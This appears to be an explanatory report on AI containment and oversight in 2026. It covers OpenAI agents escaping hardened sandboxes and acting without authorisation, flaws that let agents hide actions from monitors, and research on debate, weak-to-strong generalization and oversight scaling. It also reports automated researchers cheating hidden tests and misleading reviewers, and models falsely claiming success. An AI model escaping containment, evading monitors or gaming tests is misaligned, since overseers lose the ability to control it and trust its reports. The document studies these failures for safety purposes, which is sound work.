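OpenAI has since searched more widely for similar behaviour. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026). That number does not measure how serious the cases were or how many involved products customers use, but it makes the description of July as an outlier less reassuring. One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought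 it might be the last one people get.

### Building stronger sandboxes

OpenAI responded by suspending research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It examined each kind of work before letting it resume. By mid-August it required stronger sandboxes for any code a model had written, and it was redesigning its network so that a model could not get out by breaking into just one service. OpenAI said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

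A research model got out again in September by exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, resuming only after barring that training from using the internet at all.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new design. Models train in an offline environment behind several layers of isolation, and OpenAI set teams of its strongest models to attack those layers. The attacking agents did the same things agents had done in July. They escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine whatever runs inside them), found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that should have been separate.

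OpenAI says it fixed the flaws that these agents found. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites and programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Even a carefully designed sandbox contains a lot of software written by others, and a capable model needs to find only one useful flaw in it.

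Attacking a sandbox with capable agents is a much better test than waiting to see whether anything escapes. It meets the demand for an adaptive attack, and it found real faults before training resumed. But the attackers were only as capable as OpenAI's current models, and a more capable successor could find a way out that they missed. OpenAI would therefore have to repeat the test with each new generation and could never show that it had found every flaw.

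On 22 October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had carried it out earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers discussing the July attack doubted that better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

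OpenAI now also requires a safety case before it begins a large training run, which is as early as Feakins and colleagues wanted the work to start. Because nobody can test a model before it exists, the safety case has to rely on evidence from smaller runs and on the strength of the sandbox, and sandboxes had a poor record in 2026.

### Whether stopping is a working mechanism

OpenAI repeatedly stopped work when its safeguards fell short. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. A broader pause in September covered most training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools.

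OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity tests for about two days in early July, but it repaired only one flaw and missed the larger problem. Agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed.

Another pause that summer went better, producing both a repair and a measurement of its effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff had used for long tasks, where it failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added monitoring. When it replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The replay covered only a small set of failures that the company already knew about.

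In September OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal alignment tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Here safety testing led a company to withhold a model from the public, which prevented any harm the model might have caused in public use, but also any benefit.

It did not remove the fault that made the release unsafe. By December the UK institute was reporting test results for a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Whether that version is safe depends on whether OpenAI fixed the fault in the meantime.

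Cancelling a release would not have protected Hugging Face either, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack. To prevent that kind of harm, a company has to be willing to stop training and testing as well, and its staff have to do so sooner than those on call did in June. Under OpenAI's newer monitoring rules, staff who are in doubt should lean towards pausing. The company is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alarm.

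Even then, the company decides what its rules are and whether to keep them. In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop developing systems it could not adequately safeguard. Anthropic had made a similar pledge, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped it from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

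A serious argument for that change is that if a careful company pauses alone, a less careful one may overtake it, and the pause may achieve little. But this exception weakens the promise most when competition is closest, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to take risks.

Anthropic nevertheless announced its pretraining delay nine months after dropping the pledge. Because companies can evidently stop without a binding promise, and can withdraw a promise before it forces them to stop, outsiders who depend on the decision cannot reliably predict it.

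## Supervising work that people cannot check

Safety training and monitoring both depend on a person or another model recognising a bad result. OpenAI's staff could see that what their agents had done to Hugging Face was wrong once they read it. On harder tasks, a person might read everything a model wrote and still not know whether it was right. Optimists and critics disagree most about these cases.

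### Why human approval becomes a poor guide

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid. A fuzzy task has no such test, though people may still judge it well, as they do when deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think alignment research is full of these. One example is deciding whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a much larger one.

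Training a model on human approval can make its mistakes harder to find. Suppose its research reports contain 100 mistakes and reviewers can spot 80 of them. If training penalises every mistake the reviewers spot, the model may stop making those 80. Reviewers then find no mistakes in the reports, which still contain 20 of a kind that reviewers miss.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system doing research that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can infer the test's purpose from the filename. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but catching them will get harder as the work becomes more difficult.

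Human scientists make bad judgements too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and they abandoned the idea only after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can rely on this kind of correction, because they might release a dangerous system before discovering that a safety assessment was too optimistic.

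### Letting two models argue

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. A judge who would never have found the flaw in a long argument may be able to confirm it once the other debater points it out. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, the honest side should usually win, and developers can use the verdicts as rewards in training.

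To test this, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't, so they often ask about a story that only the debaters have read. They can compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes several experiments in which judges were more accurate with a debate than with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many human judges made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

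Outperforming a single adviser who often lies is a modest achievement for debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that early experiments with reading passages often found debate no better than simple baselines.

A newer experiment is more encouraging about human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), researchers recorded what judges believed before each debate to separate the debate's effect from prior knowledge. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a reported p-value of 1.0, this rise is no evidence of a real effect.

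When weaker language models acted as judges, the results ranged from significant improvements to declines. This inconsistency is a practical problem because a company can't pay people to judge every example in a large training run. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a more favorable view of AI judges. It tests debate as a source of rewards, using a weak judge that reads a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument.

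Changing the rules of debate may also help. In a collaborative version, the models reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. This version raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by 27.5% in the best case.

A judge can reach the right verdict and still get the wrong impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can use true evidence selectively to influence how the judge interprets it. For example, a judge might correctly conclude that a model passed a safety test but greatly overestimate what the test proved.

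### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalization relies on a capable model already knowing how to do a task well, so that an imperfect teacher only has to show it which task to do. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of human supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual experiment:

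1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. It becomes the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label new examples, and fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its performance, the strong ceiling, shows how well the student could have done with a perfect teacher.

Researchers then calculate the performance gap recovered:

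PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the strong ceiling 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. This means the student has closed three-quarters of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would copy the mistakes too. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, which improved results on most of their datasets. But this also reinforces any mistakes of the student's own. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses the method mathematically and finds that the main limits are the quality of the weak teacher and the training objective,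 and that too much training can lead the student to fit the teacher's errors.

The method also works less well when the teacher is much weaker than the student, which is the situation it is meant for. An image-recognition experiment in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) compared students trained by a weaker teacher with students trained on correct labels. When the teacher was nearly as good as the students trained on correct labels, its own students made up much of the difference, and they made up steadily less as the teacher got worse.

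Nobody could calculate a PGR for work beyond human ability, because measuring the strong ceiling requires correct answers. Developers would have to assume that a method that did well on tasks people can check would also do well on tasks they can't.

### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game. A strong model tries to get away with something, and a weaker overseer tries to stop it. Each has an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players, and the overseer's chance of winning is

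P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

where S is the strong model's rating at the game and O is the overseer's. With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time, and at 800 points behind about 1%.

A model's rating at one game can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that a model needs some minimum general ability to play at all. Above that, they assume its skill rises in a straight line with general ability until more ability no longer improves its results, as when two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses. If the line is steeper for overseers than for the models they watch, oversight can become easier as both improve.

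Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other and fitted lines to the results. They then estimated what would happen if the strong model were 400 points ahead in general ability. Their calculation allows for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so three steps that each have an 80% chance of success have only a 51% chance of all succeeding. The table shows the results for the number of steps that gave the best chance of success.

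| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Overseer's estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among players who are trying to vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win over a judge choosing between two opposing answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate had lost nearly all its value at this gap, because its 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The rates in the other games are far lower, but random play almost never wins those games. The fitted lines are somewhat more encouraging, since better judges were right more often while stronger debaters were no more successful at persuading them.

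In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the models that wrote backdoors more than it helped their overseers. This was because stronger models more often produced a program that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

These percentages don't predict how often people would lose control of a real system. The games are simple, the models deceived their overseers because they were instructed to, and a fictional escape is much easier than a real one from a company. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to fool the judge. The study is better evidence that how well oversight works depends heavily on the task, and that the success rate in these games generally fell as the gap widened.

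### Research that a computer can grade

Jan Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic spent "a good chunk of 2025" trying to supervise hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve. If so, the techniques may be good and the tests unsuitable, but the team still has no evidence that the techniques work.

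Leike wants automated researchers to make progress on problems where success can be measured numerically. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an attempt in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong generalization. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on new mathematics data and 0.47 on new coding data.

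When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4, performance improved by only half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the fuller account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect they adapted it poorly, and warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

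The agents cheated as well. Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether their score rose. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of the tricks they found, and the agents found new ways to cheat when the researchers tried to stop them.

### Ten failures in August

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report a larger study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They chose ten failures that public tests can already measure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the agents followed the same procedure:

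1. Four agents survey published research and write shared notes.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each choose a method and describe it in a short paper before they see any results, so that they can't invent a justification afterwards.
3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checks the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. Each agent uses its method to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
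5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety tests. It rejects any method that clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
6. The agents read one another's results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

On each test, the method is scored by the share of the gap it closes between the original model's result and a perfect result. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these scores. Because this mean is zero if any score is zero, they can't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring another.

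The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test that the agents never saw. They also did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison in open-ended audits, where another model invented new situations. The improvement remained when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals (4.5 times in the deception experiment). In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights. But methods that agents developed against only one test did not carry over to other tests.

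The improvements were sometimes modest. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% to 29% of the gap. The check for damage was also lenient. An appendix to the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The samples were so small that the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

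### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30, covering seven failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

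Chen and colleagues say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". The human researchers submitted a written plan that they could not test or revise, while the agents could learn from each result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it is partly luck. In a fair comparison, the human researchers could run experiments too. The result does show that agents can search for methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour paid to people in the study.

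Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. People had still chosen the failures and the tests and set the rules, and those choices are much harder for a computer to grade.

In an early trial on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts over 60 hours. After training on the best dataset, which had about 2,400 examples, the unfinished model scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. The result is more promising than the April trial with Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 5 had spent those 60 hours trying to raise the score on that same audit, which covers only ten failures.

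None of this measures how the methods would affect real users. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which commercial models usually undergo. They acknowledge that agents can't work this way on failures too new or rare to have a test, and that failures that appear only after days of work would take much longer to study.

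### Mistakes that related models share

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. No cheating attempt became a reported result. However, the monitor can't show how much cheating it missed, and a single model, Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating. In the main audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the situations and graded the responses.

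Chen and colleagues use tests with fixed scoring rules, which give some protection against a blind spot that all these models share. Fuzzy research lacks that protection. Bowkis and colleagues develop an objection about shared errors that a reader raised to Leike's essay. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing the research are not sabotaging anything.

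They give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose people initially put the chance of scheming at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even if nobody made a mistake in any individual paper.

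Human researchers share assumptions, but copies of one model also share weights and training data, and they can produce far more papers than people have time to read. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate doesn't solve this problem, because it breaks a claim into steps that a judge can accept or reject. But a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain findings that depend on one another in ways nobody fully knows.

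Transformer suggests that when models help train their successors, flaws could build up as in a game of telephone. An instruction to check work carefully could gradually become an instruction to make the work look carefully checked.

Leike expects human experts to catch such problems, and Anthropic hopes better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train models to judge work that is hard to verify. Anthropic has not yet shown that the methods its agents found can do this.

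Researchers can test the objection without waiting for superhuman models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts AI help on problems that experts can grade, or using research questions that scientists answered after a model's training data ended. They also propose hiding errors in a collection of papers to see whether AI-assisted reviewers find them.

### What proofs can cover

A mathematical proof can cover untested cases if someone can state exactly what it should prove. Theorists have proved that some forms of debate protect a judge against dishonest debaters, and in some versions the judge has to inspect only a small part of a much larger computation. But a proof about whether a claim is true does not rule out the misleading presentation that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes.

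*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a guarantee about how often an agent breaks the rules. Users choose a target rate, and the system adjusts its caution as it learns about violations. With a target of 10%, the violation rate was 10.9% in a test based on text adventures and 9.7% in a programming test, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent instructed to insert security flaws.

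A violation rate of 10% would be far too high for a dangerous system. Lowering the target would still leave a more basic problem, because the main guarantee assumes the system learns exactly how bad each step was right after the agent takes it. The method tolerates limited errors and delays in this information, but people can't reliably provide it for work they can't judge.
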